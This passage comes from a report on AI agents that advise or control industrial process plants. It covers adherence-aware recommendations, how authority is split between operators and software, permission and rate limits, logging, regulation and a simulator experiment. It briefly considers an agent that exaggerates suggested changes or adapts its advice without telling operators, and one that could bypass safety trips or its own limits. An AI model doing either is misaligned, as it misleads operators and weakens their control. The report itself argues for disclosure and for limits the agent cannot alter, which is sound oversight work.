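It follows that there is always a best suggestion policy that is stationary (it depends only on the current state) and deterministic (it gives one suggestion per state). The agent doesn't have to randomize its suggestions or track how often the operator has refused. The best policy changes only at certain levels of adherence. In the example, it is "hold" up to 83% and "push" above that, so a small error in estimating adherence usually doesn't change which policy is best.

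Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also prove that the return of the best suggestion policy never falls as adherence rises. For example, an agent whose suggestions are followed 90% of the time can match one whose suggestions are followed 70% of the time. It makes its intended suggestion in seven cases out of nine and suggests the operator's habitual action in the other two, so the operator carries out the intended action 70% of the time. The best policy at 90% adherence therefore can't do worse than the best policy at 70%. The same argument shows that the best policy can't do worse than the operator's habit alone.

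This guarantee holds only if the agent recalculates its suggestions for the new level of adherence. In the example, the recalculated value stays at 5 up to the threshold and then rises to 10. A fixed suggestion to push has no such guarantee, as the table shows.

### What ignoring adherence costs

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that, in theory, ignoring adherence can do unlimited harm. For any adherence strictly between 0 and 100%, they can construct a process in which advice designed for an operator who always follows it does worse than no advice, by any margin they choose. In one of their examples, which has five states and resembles the column, the recommended plan is only slightly better than the operator's habit, so the operator has to follow it more than 95% of the time for it to help at all.

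They constructed these processes to make the point, and the losses are smaller in their more ordinary example, where a machine gradually wears out and an operator decides at each step whether to repair it or wait. If the operator's habit is always to wait, ignoring adherence loses up to 13.3% of the achievable return, but there is no loss once adherence reaches 88%. If the operator's habit is to repair the machine when it breaks down, the loss is at most 4%, and no more than about 0.5% once adherence reaches 35%.

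The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on what operators do when they refuse a suggestion. Training them to back off without being told could be another remedy for the column. If half of those who ignore the suggestion to back off still do it on their own, the threshold for pushing falls from 83% to 67%.

Adherence also doesn't affect the choice of advice when actions have no effect on later states. The best action is then the best suggestion, however often operators refuse it. The problem is therefore most serious in start-ups and other transitions, where each step prepares for the next.

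### Learning how often operators follow

An agent rarely knows in advance how likely an operator is to follow its suggestions (the operator's adherence). *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos, 2023) proposes estimating adherence during use as $\hat\theta$, the share of suggestions the person has followed so far. If an operator has followed 14 out of 20 suggestions and then follows the next one, the estimate rises from 70% to 71%.

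The agent uses this estimate when it updates its Q-values:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma\left(\hat\theta \max_{a'} Q(s',a') + (1-\hat\theta)\,Q(s',h)\right) - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the old value. Ordinary Q-learning would use only the maximum, which assumes that the best action always comes next. For the column, it would value a push at 10. With an estimated adherence of 70%, the modified version values a push at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, ignoring discounting, so it recommends holding instead.

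Faros and colleagues tested the method on two simulated problems, the worn machine and a shop deciding how much stock to order. With true adherence set to 70%, the method earned a higher average reward on both than ordinary Q-learning or the habit alone. When they varied adherence, the advantage over the habit was slight below 50% and clear above it. No people took part, so the tests show only that the calculation works if people behave as the model assumes.

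They also prove that the Q-values converge to the correct values, but the proof requires a learning rate that shrinks over time, and the simulations kept it at 0.9. Trial and error is a greater obstacle for a plant, because in advisory mode the agent would have to show operators suggestions that it has no good evidence for.

The estimate of adherence can also mislead. If a suggestion matches the habit, nobody can tell whether the operator followed it. Suppose 80 of 100 suggestions match the habit, and operators follow 10 of the other 20. Counting every match as adherence gives 90%, which is high enough to recommend the push. The true figure is 50%, at which suggesting the push is worth 0 instead of 5. The program should therefore count only the cases where the suggestion and the habit differ.

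That leaves few observations. If operators followed 14 out of 20 suggestions that went against their habits, the true adherence could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%, a range that includes the threshold. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that an agent should plan for the lowest plausible value to get the best guaranteed result. For the column, that means suggesting "hold" until there is more evidence.

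But an agent that only suggests holding will get no more evidence about whether operators would follow other advice, because its suggestions always match their habit. It could keep suggesting "hold" for years after operators have become willing to push and back off. Exercises on a training simulator would be a safer way to find out. Engineers could bring the simulated column close to its limits, suggest backing off, and count how many operators do so.

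### When to suggest nothing

An agent can also stay silent. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, add this option to the model and subtract a small penalty from the agent's reward each time it makes a suggestion. The agent then makes a suggestion only if following its policy from that point on would gain at least the penalty amount over giving no further advice. Operators may find it easier to set a budget, such as an average of no more than three suggestions an hour. Chen and colleagues show that the agent can also work within a budget, without retraining for each new one.

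Their simulated player, a program with fixed habits, guides a bird through a grid, collecting stars and avoiding walls. One type is greedy for stars and another is cautious. The greedy type does well in the first part of the map, which has almost no walls, and the agent advises it mainly in the later parts. The agent gives the cautious type hardly any advice in the middle part, which is mostly walls.

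The penalty for making a suggestion should rise with the number of active alarms, so that the agent makes fewer suggestions during an alarm flood. A budget for suggestions would need an exception for rare ones that prevent serious damage, because a limit that holds only on average could leave none available when the column approaches a trip.

### Offering several acceptable actions

Operators may refuse some suggestions because being given only one option leaves them no way to use what they know. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, propose that the agent offer a set of actions and let the person choose. Their main application is medicine, where several treatments often have nearly the same expected result and a doctor may know of a reason to prefer one.

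The set comes with a guarantee. The program calculates the expected return if the person always picks the worst action on offer:

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \min_{a' \in \Pi(s')} Q(s',a'),$$

where $\Pi(s')$ is the set offered in the next state. It accepts a collection of sets only if this worst case stays within a chosen margin of the best possible return, say 5%.

The sets can't be chosen separately for each state. Suppose the best return is 100, and taking the second-best action reduces it by 4 at one step and by another 4 at a later step. Offering both actions at only one of these steps keeps the worst case at 96, but offering both at each step lowers it to 92. Milani Fard and Pineau therefore have to search over combinations of sets, which takes exponentially longer as the number of states and actions grows. Their method can handle a few hundred state-action pairs.

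The guarantee also applies only if operators choose from the set. A set gives them more freedom, but the plan can still depend on their cooperation. For the column, holding earns only half as much as pushing and then backing off, so with a 5% margin the program would offer only "push", then only "back off". An operator who pushed but didn't then back off would trip the plant.

The largest test of the idea removed this problem by blocking every action the agent didn't suggest. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,600 people online to play 16,000 rounds of a wildfire game on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player extinguishes one burning tile, while the fire spreads at random from the others. An agent trained by reinforcement learning scores every burning tile from 0 to 1. Players can choose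 only tiles that score within a set distance of the best score, give or take a little random noise. At a distance of 0, the agent in effect decides alone, and at a distance of 1, the player can choose any burning tile.

With the best setting, around 0.1, players scored 29.65% better than people who played without restrictions and 2.31% better than the agent alone. The agent alone was already far better than unaided players. People can therefore improve on a good agent when they choose among options that the agent rates as nearly equal.

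The gain over the agent is small, and it may be slightly overstated if the researchers picked the best setting using the same games. Straitouri and colleagues call the game a toy task. An experienced operator would probably start much closer to the agent's level than an online player did, which would leave less to gain from the restriction. But an operator has information that the agent lacks, such as a report from someone standing next to a pump, so the gain from letting the operator choose could be larger.

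The experiment also did not test advisory mode, because it blocked actions. A control room could instead show the acceptable range and let the operator leave it, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain. Milani Fard and Pineau report an experiment in which people who received hints while navigating a website did better than either people alone or the computer alone. Hints are closer to what an operator would see, though a wrong click on a website is easy to undo.

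### Operators don't refuse at random

In the basic model, adherence is a single number, and each refusal is independent of the one before. Neither assumption is likely to hold in a control room. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet expect people to follow suggestions more often when the suggestions are close to their habits, and perhaps to refuse more often when a situation is critical. Workload could lower or raise adherence, since a busy operator may ignore the agent's suggestions or accept whatever it suggests.

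The calculation can use a separate adherence value for each state and action. For the column, whether pushing is better than holding depends only on how reliably the operator will back off afterwards, when the column is near its limits and alarms may be sounding. How readily operators accept a push in calm conditions doesn't affect that choice, but calm conditions would make up almost all of a monthly adherence average.

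Operators may also follow a suggestion only partly. If the agent suggests raising the reflux by 10%, a cautious operator might raise it by 5%. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) allows for this by modelling the probability of every possible action, given the suggestion and the situation. The agent would need far more data to learn all these probabilities than to learn one number.

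Refusals can also be linked over time. Suppose that 70% of operators follow every suggestion on their shift and the other 30% follow none. Those who refuse never start the push, so nobody abandons it halfway. Suggesting the push is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5, not 2.2. The best suggestion changes even though average adherence is still 70%.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that a refusal contains no information. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a study of Alibaba warehouses, where a program recommended a box for each order. Workers sometimes correctly chose a smaller box because the program didn't account for items that could be folded or squeezed. In a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, merchants overrode recommendations 71% of the time. Their changes raised profits on products whose sales were growing but lowered them on products in decline, reducing overall profitability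 by almost 6%.

More adherence can be worse when operators refuse for good reasons. Suppose that on 30% of days the column's cooling is weak and any push ends in a trip. The agent has no sensor for this, but operators notice it and refuse to push on exactly those days. They follow every suggestion on other days. Adherence to the push is then 70%, and suggesting it is worth 8.5. If operators followed every suggestion without checking, the push would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. The agent would then do better to suggest holding, which is worth only 5.

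The proof that the return never falls applies only when the agent's model of the plant is complete. When operators know something the agent doesn't, persuading them to comply can lose the plant money. The recorded reasons for refusals, already useful for retraining, would also help show which refusals are well founded. If operators often give the same reason, such as weak cooling, engineers should add a sensor for it before trying to raise adherence.

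### Should the agent reveal that it has adapted its advice?

Past advice can also change adherence. An operator who has received many pointless suggestions may stop reading them. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026), which is about health advice for patients, models this as a level of engagement that rises or falls depending on what the program asks the patient to do. A planner that tracks this level can ask more or less of the patient to keep them engaged over the long run. Similarly, a control-room agent could leave out a useful but minor suggestion so that the operator is more likely to follow an important one later.

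Whether the agent plans for refusals or tries to prevent them, its suggestions depend partly on how it expects the operator to respond. The operator probably doesn't realize this and takes "Hold the feed" as advice based only on the state of the column. In the example, the agent would suggest pushing if it could rely on the operator to back off.

Disclosing this estimate has practical benefits. An operator who is ready to carry out the push loses 5 each time the agent suggests holding without disclosing it, and can't correct an estimate they don't know exists. The operator also can't properly judge a recommendation without knowing what it is based on.

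The case for disclosure is even stronger if the agent exaggerates. If operators usually make half of a suggested change, an agent can get a 10% increase in reflux by suggesting 20%. But a new operator who trusts the agent would make the full 20% increase and disturb the column. If experienced operators found out, they would probably discount the suggestions even further, and the agent would learn to exaggerate more. An agent that advises on a real plant should never be allowed to exaggerate, even if doing so improves its average performance.

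A message such as "you follow 70% of suggestions" would take up screen space and could annoy operators or pressure them to comply. It might also prompt them to make promises they can't keep when the column is close to a trip. Estimating adherence for each operator would improve the advice, but it would also create a record of who obeys the agent, which a manager could misuse.

A better solution is to state the condition under which the advice would change. The screen could show, "Hold the feed. Raising it would earn more, but only if you lower it again within ten minutes. Otherwise the plant will probably trip." The message tells operators what the plan depends on without passing judgement on them. Operators who raise the feed also know from the start that they will have to lower it again, which may make them more likely to do so. Engineers could test this on a training simulator by comparing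 the message with a plain suggestion to raise the feed.

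## Who has the final decision, and how is that built into the system?

An agent needs to plan for refusals only if the operator can refuse, which depends on how engineers connect the agent to the plant. ENEOS Materials ran the same distillation column first in advisory mode and then in closed loop. This change moved decision authority, meaning the right and practical ability to determine what happens to the plant, from the operators to the agent.

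### Levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how much of that work a computer could take over. Its ten-level scale is still a common way to describe how a person and a computer divide the work. At level 1 the person does the whole job. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options or picks one, and the person decides what to do. At level 5 the computer carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it announces the choice in time for the person to stop it. From level 7 upwards the computer acts alone, and the levels differ mostly in how much it tells the person afterwards.

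If the operator doesn't answer, a level 5 system takes no action, while a level 6 system goes ahead. In a control room, this difference matters most during an alarm flood, when operators are least likely to answer.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split a task into four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. They did this because a single scale can't describe a system that automates one part of a task and leaves another to people.

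| | Sensing | Analysis | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm | Automatic | Software compares a reading with a limit | Operator | Operator |
| Formaldehyde advisory system | Automatic | Software identifies the fault | Software suggests, operator decides | Operator |
| Agent in closed loop | Automatic | Software | Software | Software |
| Safety instrumented system | Automatic | Fixed logic | Fixed logic | Automatic |

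Operators of the formaldehyde plant carry out every action by hand and formally have the final decision. But unless they check the readings themselves, they depend on the software for the diagnosis, so they may have less control in practice.

Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes the operator's work rather than just reducing it, and can add new coordination tasks. An approval button, for example, requires someone to read and answer every request.

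The levels are less useful for predicting how well people will perform. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which participants did significantly worse when they and the software generated options together than when either did so alone. Automating the choice between options lowered participants' workload and raised their situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. Performance therefore didn't rise or fall steadily with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a commentary by the human-factors researcher Kaber, agree with him that models based on levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers of real control rooms face.

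### Five ways to divide the decision

The question of who has the final decision is more practical for a control room when divided into three: who starts an action, what happens if the operator does not respond, and who can stop the action.

| Arrangement | Who starts the action | If the operator is silent | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest only | Operator | Nothing happens | Operator, by not acting |
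| Act after approval | Software, once the operator approves | Nothing happens, and the request expires | Operator, by refusing or later taking over |
| Act unless vetoed | Software, when a countdown ends | The action goes ahead | Operator, during the countdown or later |
| Act within limits, with override | Software, immediately | The agent keeps acting | Operator, by switching the agent off |
| Check the operator's own action | Operator | There is nothing to check | Operator, or the software if it can block |

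The safety instrumented system can shut equipment down in all five arrangements. "Suggest only" is advisory mode, and "act within limits" is a form of closed loop. Two of the others fall between these, and the check is separate from that range.

Abbas and colleagues propose most of these for the formaldehyde plant, partly on the basis of interviews with control-room operators and industry experts, but they tested only the suggestions. They consider automation after approval useful where software can react faster than a person, as in the overheating-reactor scenario. Having the operator approve each change in cooling water would remove that advantage, so the operator would have to approve a whole task, such as "control the cooling-water temperature for the next ten minutes". The software would then be acting within limits for those ten minutes.

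In this version of the check, the software warns the operator about the consequences of an action but doesn't block it, so the operator keeps the final decision. If the software could block the action, it would have the final decision, even though the operator started the action. A plant that uses blocks needs a way to override them, such as a second confirmation, when the operator has information that the software lacks.

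None of the five lets the agent decide when to take control, but Gassert and Althoff's shadow-mode method does. They would keep this arrangement in service after training, and the agent could go on learning. The situations in which it takes control could then change from month to month, and operators would have no stable rule for when they control the plant. Engineers using the method in a control room would at least have to freeze the rule and give operators an override.

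### A pressure fault in each arrangement

The methanol tank from the formaldehyde plant illustrates the differences. Suppose the automatic nitrogen control fails and the flow drops to 1 m³/h (the timings in this example are invented). The pressure is 101,700 pascals and falls by 400 a minute. After ten and a half minutes it reaches 97,500 pascals, and the protective system stops the pump, which halts production. The software recommends switching to manual control and setting the flow to 5.6 m³/h, which would stop the fall. The operator is busy with a reactor alarm for the first five minutes.

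| Arrangement | When the flow changes | Pressure at that time | If the operator never responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest only | Minute 6 | 99,300 | Pump stops |
| Act after approval | Minute 5 | 99,700 | Pump stops |
| Act unless vetoed, two-minute countdown | Minute 2 | 100,900 | Fault corrected |
| Act within limits | Immediately | 101,700 | Fault corrected |
| Check the operator's own action | Minute 8 | 98,500 | Pump stops |

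Without an approval button, an operator who receives a suggestion needs a minute to open the tank display, switch to manual and enter the value. The button saves that minute, but it also removes the reason to open the display, where the operator might have noticed another problem.

With only the check, the operator needs three minutes to work out the remedy from the written procedures. Suppose they then leave out the decimal point and type 56. The software warns that this much nitrogen could burst the tank, and the operator corrects the entry. The check prevented an accident that none of the other arrangements would have caused in this case, but it did nothing about the five minutes when nobody was looking at the tank.

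On these numbers, the arrangements that don't wait for the operator do best, provided the diagnosis is right. When the main nitrogen supply fails, the system first diagnoses a fault in the control valve and corrects the mistake ten seconds later. By then, an agent that acts immediately has already switched the controller to manual for no benefit. With a two-minute countdown, the software can withdraw the wrong action before it takes effect, even if the operator hasn't looked at the screen.

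A faulty pressure gauge would be worse. If the gauge reads low when the real pressure is normal, the extra nitrogen pushes the tank towards bursting. After ten seconds the gauge still reads low, so the software has no basis for changing its action. An operator might compare the reading with a second gauge, but only if the system waits long enough. Whether the gain in speed justifies acting without asking the operator depends on how fast a fault develops and how often the software is wrong.

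### Permissions and limits

The software, not just the manual, should give the operator the final decision. A control system keeps a list of the accounts that may read or change each value. In advisory mode, the agent's account should only have permission to read, so that the agent can't move a valve even if its program contains an error or an intruder takes it over.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from six other countries wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance on adding AI to the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. It recommends that plants push data out to the AI system and give it no standing access to the control network. The AI's suggestions can then appear on a separate screen, and the operator enters them into the control system by hand. This helps keep an intruder from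 moving valves through the AI system, but the intruder could still falsify the advice on the screen.

Any arrangement in which the software acts needs a way to send values back to the plant. When the operator must approve each change, a safe design lets the agent write to only one field, the requested setpoint. After the operator presses the button, the control system copies the request into the real setpoint. The alternative is for the agent's own program to wait for the button press and then write to the real setpoint. The screen looks the same, but only a few lines of code separate approval from closed-loop control, and a software update could remove them without anyone in the control room noticing.

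The control system should also limit how far and how fast the agent can move a value. If $u_{t-1}$ is the current setpoint, $a_t$ the agent's request and $\Delta$ the largest change allowed per step, the new setpoint is

$$u_t = \min\big(\max(a_t,\; u_{t-1}-\Delta),\; u_{t-1}+\Delta\big),$$

and the control system then cuts off anything outside a fixed range. Suppose the nitrogen flow may change by 2 m³/h each minute and may not exceed 7. A request for 5.6 moves the flow from 1 to 3, then 5, then 5.6. A mistaken request for 56 moves it to 3, 5 and 7, where it stops.

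For the first two minutes, the mistaken request looks exactly like the correct one. The rate limit gives the operator some time, which matters because, as CISA warns, problems can escalate before operators notice them when AI directly influences control. But the limit also delays the right action by more than two minutes, so engineers can't make it as strict as possible. It also doesn't prevent slow drift. An agent could raise a reactor temperature by a tenth of a degree every ten minutes and never exceed the rate limit, so the plant also needs a cap on the total change the agent can make before someone has to approve it.

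These limits should be in the controller, outside the agent's program, and the agent's account should have no permission to change them. Otherwise an error in the agent could remove the limits meant to contain it. The interval from the influence diagram can't replace these limits, because the diagram is part of the same advisory system.

### Old suggestions and the return to manual

The agent bases each suggestion on the plant's state at that moment. If the operator takes five minutes to approve 5.6 m³/h, the tank will have lost another 2,000 pascals, and the agent might now recommend 6.3 m³/h. Abbas and colleagues consider it essential to give the agent the operator's delay as an input so that it can allow for such changes. It is simpler to have each suggestion expire, perhaps after two minutes for the tank and half an hour for a column that changes slowly. The software then has to recalculate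 the suggestion before anyone can approve it.

An expiry time doesn't help if the suggestion changes just as the operator responds. In the case where the main supply has failed, an operator could read the advice about the valve but press the button in the eleventh second, after the screen has changed to advice about the backup supply, and so approve something they hadn't read. To prevent this, each approval should apply only to one numbered suggestion, and the control system should reject it if that suggestion is no longer current. The blinking button on the formaldehyde panel is enough only because pressing it doesn't trigger any action.

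The veto countdown should likewise restart when the proposed action changes. The control system also has to detect when the agent stops sending data. Otherwise, a crashed agent could leave an old setpoint in place for hours while the display still shows the agent in control.

Taking over from the agent can itself disturb the plant. Leaving out the derivative term, a PID controller calculates its output as

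$$u = K e + I,$$

where $e$ is the present error, $K$ the controller's gain and $I$ the part that has accumulated from past errors. Suppose the agent has opened a valve to 60%, the error is 2 and the gain is 5. If $I$ is still 20 from before the agent took over, the controller will move the valve to 5 × 2 + 20 = 30% as soon as it comes back on. Engineers avoid the jump by setting $I$ to 60 − 10 = 50 at the moment of the change, so that the controller starts at 60% and moves on from there. Designers of early undersea manipulators had a similar problem, because the operator's control arm and the remote arm could be in different positions when the operator took over.

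CISA recommends that plants be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control whenever an AI system fails. In the pressure fault, though, the conventional automation is itself broken. If the agent fails after correcting the flow and the plant returns to automatic control, the flow drops again. Engineers therefore have to choose the fallback for each type of fault. For this fault, the control system could hold the last accepted flow and alert the operator.

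To take over smoothly, an operator also needs to see which setpoints the agent has changed, when, and from what values. Without that list, they would have the right to decide but would first have to work out the state of the plant.

### Independent protection and logs

The safety instrumented system should work the same way whoever controls the setpoints. It needs its own sensors, logic and valves, and the agent should not have permission to change the system's limits or switch off any part of it. An agent that could bypass a trip would have authority over the last automatic barrier, even if engineers had carefully limited its other actions.

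Even without that permission, an agent can affect how safe the system keeps the plant. The expected frequency of an accident is roughly the number of times per year the system has to act, multiplied by the probability that it fails. Suppose the system fails once in 100 times and the tank needs it once in ten years. An accident is then expected about once in 1,000 years. An agent that runs the plant closer to its limits might make the tank need the system once a year, which would mean an accident about once in 100 years, even though the system itself hasn't changed. Engineers should therefore count how often the process approaches a trip before and after they introduce an agent, even one that only makes suggestions.

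Logs make it possible to find out afterwards who decided. CISA recommends recording an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. This isn't enough in advisory mode, because the control system records only that the operator set the flow to 5.6, so anyone who later reads that record will conclude that the operator chose the number. The log has to link the operator's action to the agent's suggestion and record when the suggestion appeared, whether the operator had opened it and what they did next.

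Abbas and colleagues logged how often participants pressed the acknowledge button and how far their actions differed from the agent's suggestions. They used this difference to measure performance, assuming that the suggestions were ideal in their controlled experiment. A plant shouldn't use this difference as an error score for operators, because someone who correctly rejected bad advice would score poorly.

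### Operator or supervisor

Abbas and colleagues also suggest sending the advice to a supervisor, who would assess the whole system, decide on corrections and pass them to the operators. This would spare a busy operator from reading another panel. A supervisor can also consider several parts of the plant at once and send people to the equipment.

Sending advice through the supervisor delays the response. In the pressure fault, if the supervisor takes two minutes to read the advice and another minute to reach the operator, the pressure falls by 1,200 pascals before anyone touches the controls. The operator also receives an instruction from a superior, which is harder to refuse than a suggestion from a program, and may not learn why the software recommended it.

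Sending the advice to both the operator and the supervisor can be worse than sending it to one of them, unless the plant also has a rule for whose answer counts. Each may assume that the other is dealing with it. The supervisor may stay silent because the operator is closer to the problem, and the operator may stay silent because the supervisor hasn't objected. If the software acts unless someone vetoes it, the action would then go ahead without a decision from either.

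Approval of the agent's suggestions can be divided between the operator and the supervisor according to what each can do. Suggestions about setpoints go to the operator responsible for that part of the plant, and suggestions that require field staff, a second unit or a planned shutdown go to the supervisor. Each can see the other's suggestions, but only the recipient can approve them. The control system can enforce this with the same list of permissions that restricts the agent. Either person should be able to veto an action, though. If an emergency requires a shutdown, the operator should be able to start it without waiting for the supervisor.

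### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that it classes as high-risk, and this requirement does not apply yet. Under the Act as amended in 2026, it starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these people must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output in any particular situation, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, particularly when a system gives recommendations.

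An advisory agent easily meets the requirement that people can disregard it. Reversing an output is harder in a plant because, although an operator can lower a flow again, some damage, such as a collapsed tank, can't be undone. Operators must have the chance to override actions that could cause such damage before they happen. The stop button for the AI system needs to be separate from the plant's emergency shutdown button, because an operator who distrusts the agent will usually want to switch it off and keep the column running.

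Article 14 doesn't prescribe any of the five arrangements. Each could comply, except perhaps a check that blocks the operator's action and that the operator can't override. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no comparable rule for actions that a plant agent proposes, such as opening a valve.

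The high-risk category also leaves out many plants. For infrastructure, Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This can include a water works or a power station. The list does not include refineries or chemical plants, so it would not cover the formaldehyde plant or the methanol column. Annex I might cover an agent that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment.

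Not every agent in a power station is a safety component. The Act as adopted in 2024 defines a safety component as one that has a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. An agent that advises operators on an overheating boiler would probably qualify. DeepThermal recommends air settings to save coal, so it has no obvious safety function, but a bad recommendation could disturb the furnace pressure. Its developers could argue that the operators and the protective system would prevent any danger. If that argument holds, Article 14 may not apply.

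In US nuclear plants, a long-standing regulation, 10 CFR 50.54, allows only licensed operators to manipulate the controls that directly affect a reactor's reactivity or power. Anyone using other equipment that could affect reactivity or power needs the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. Advisory mode fits this rule well because the licensed operator still carries out the action. The rule was written with people in mind, and reactors have long had automatic control and protection, so it doesn't settle how much a learning agent may do in closed loop. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began a broad revision of its rules in 2025, so the wording may change.

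### Standards and official advice

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants. Regulators and contracting parties often treat it as the accepted way to meet legal safety duties, although it isn't a law. It requires the protective system to be independent enough of the ordinary control system that a control failure can't compromise it. It also generally calls for a manual way to trigger the protective equipment, such as an emergency stop button, without going through the protective system's own logic.

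The standard therefore covers in detail what an agent must not be able to interfere with, but barely addresses who chooses a setpoint. It becomes relevant to the agent's advice if a company counts the agent's warnings among the measures that keep the risk of an accident acceptable. The company would then have to show how often the warnings fail, which is difficult for a neural network in conditions it wasn't trained on.

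CISA's guidance comes closest to answering who decides. It recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop and states that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. It also advises that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these environments, which would rule out some uses of the language-model systems that apply their own recovery plans. But the guidance is voluntary, and it does not call for a ban on AI control without a human in the loop or give a figure for how much is too much.

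CISA often uses "owners and operators" for the companies that run infrastructure, so its recommendation that contracts give "the operator" control over switching AI features on and off could mean the company rather than the person on shift. A company could follow the advice and still give the switch only to its engineers, who may be off site when the agent goes wrong at night.

For a chemical plant outside the high-risk category, neither the AI Act nor IEC 61511 settles whether an agent should suggest a setpoint or apply it. The company decides, within its general duty to run the plant safely. CISA advises companies to define roles and responsibilities in advance, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. The definition has to be specific to be useful to an operator. For example, it could state that the agent may trim the reflux within 2% without asking, that any change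 to the nitrogen flow needs the operator's approval, and that only a named engineer, with the shift supervisor's agreement, may change whether an action needs approval.

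## Do operators perform better with an agent's suggestions?

The experiment on the simulated formaldehyde plant compared people who received an agent's suggestions with people who didn't. Most of the participants were students. Those with suggestions began to correct two faults in the methanol tank about three minutes sooner. In the third and hardest scenario, the difference was not statistically significant. Across all three scenarios, the consequences for the plant were about equally serious in both groups, and the participants with suggestions may have understood less of what was happening.

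### How the experiment worked

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 23 volunteers given written procedures on a screen with 25 given the same procedures plus the suggestion box. Most were master's students in chemical engineering. On a scale from 1 to 5, both groups rated their familiarity with industry at 3 on average and with control rooms at 2.

The two groups were part of a larger experiment with 92 people (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Experiment data*). The other two groups had procedures on paper, and only one of them saw the alarms sorted by priority. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the group without sorted alarms reacted more slowly than the rest and opened more displays than necessary. The 23 people without suggestions therefore had a fairly good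 interface, which makes the comparison a harder test of the suggestions than one with a cluttered control room.

Participants trained for an hour and then worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each. In the first, the automatic nitrogen control failed, and they had to keep a low-pressure switch from tripping within seven minutes of the first alarm. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to prevent the tank from imploding. In the third, a temperature controller failed in the heat recovery section, and they had to keep the reactor from overheating while many other alarms sounded.

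### How quickly people acted

Reaction time is the time to the first control action, such as switching the nitrogen valve to manual. Response time is the time until the participant sets the correct value. The table shows averages, with standard deviations in brackets. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the suggestions had no effect.

| Scenario | Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions | p-value |
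|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reaction | 276 (46) | 107 (131) | below 0.005 |
| 1 | Response | 339 (150) | 259 (170) | 0.07 |
| 2 | Reaction | 267 (80) | 63 (84) | below 0.005 |
| 2 | Response | 361 (103) | 155 (169) | below 0.005 |
| 3 | Reaction | 190 (117) | 117 (56) | 0.14 |
| 3 | Response | 788 (208) | 680 (226) | 0.08 |

Mietkiewicz and colleagues don't give a unit for their times, which are almost certainly in seconds. The longest average, 788, would be about 13 minutes, which fits into a scenario of 15 to 18 minutes.

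It is less clear how many participants these averages cover. The paper reports 21 per group, but if the times were recorded in whole seconds, 21 of them can't average 276.30, the exact figure for the first entry. The averages fit 23 people per group, except in the third scenario, where the average for the group with suggestions fits 21. The discrepancy makes little difference to the results, but it is one of several inconsistencies in the reports on this experiment.

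In the first scenario, the standard deviation of reaction times with suggestions is larger than their mean. Since times can't be negative, most participants must have reacted quickly while a few took several minutes. Amazu and colleagues saw that several participants didn't immediately notice the suggestion and many preferred the written procedures, which would explain the slow reactions. Some turned to the suggestions only when they realised they had no time to work through a procedure.

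Participants with suggestions also lost part of their lead in the first scenario. They switched to manual 169 seconds earlier on average but finished setting the flow only 80 seconds earlier, a difference just short of significance. This is possibly because the agent updates its suggested value as the pressure changes. Abbas and colleagues define the response time as the time of the last control action, so someone who keeps following the updates gets a longer response time than someone who sets one value and leaves it.

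Much of the faster reaction may come from the earlier warning. The system can report a fault before any alarm sounds, and Amazu and colleagues mention that suggestions arrived early enough for the researchers to ask about them in the second minute. People without suggestions had to wait for an alarm. Their reaction times in the first scenario lie close together, as one would expect if they were all waiting for the same event. It is unclear from the definitions when timing starts, but if it starts with the scenario, the 169 seconds include this wait. The extra time is still useful to an operator, but an ordinary alarm set to trigger earlier might provide much of it.

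### Why the third scenario was harder

The scenario with the most alarms is the one where the experiment found no significant benefit from the agent's suggestions. Abbas and colleagues nevertheless recommend their system for situations where an operator is overloaded, which is when suggestions should be most useful.

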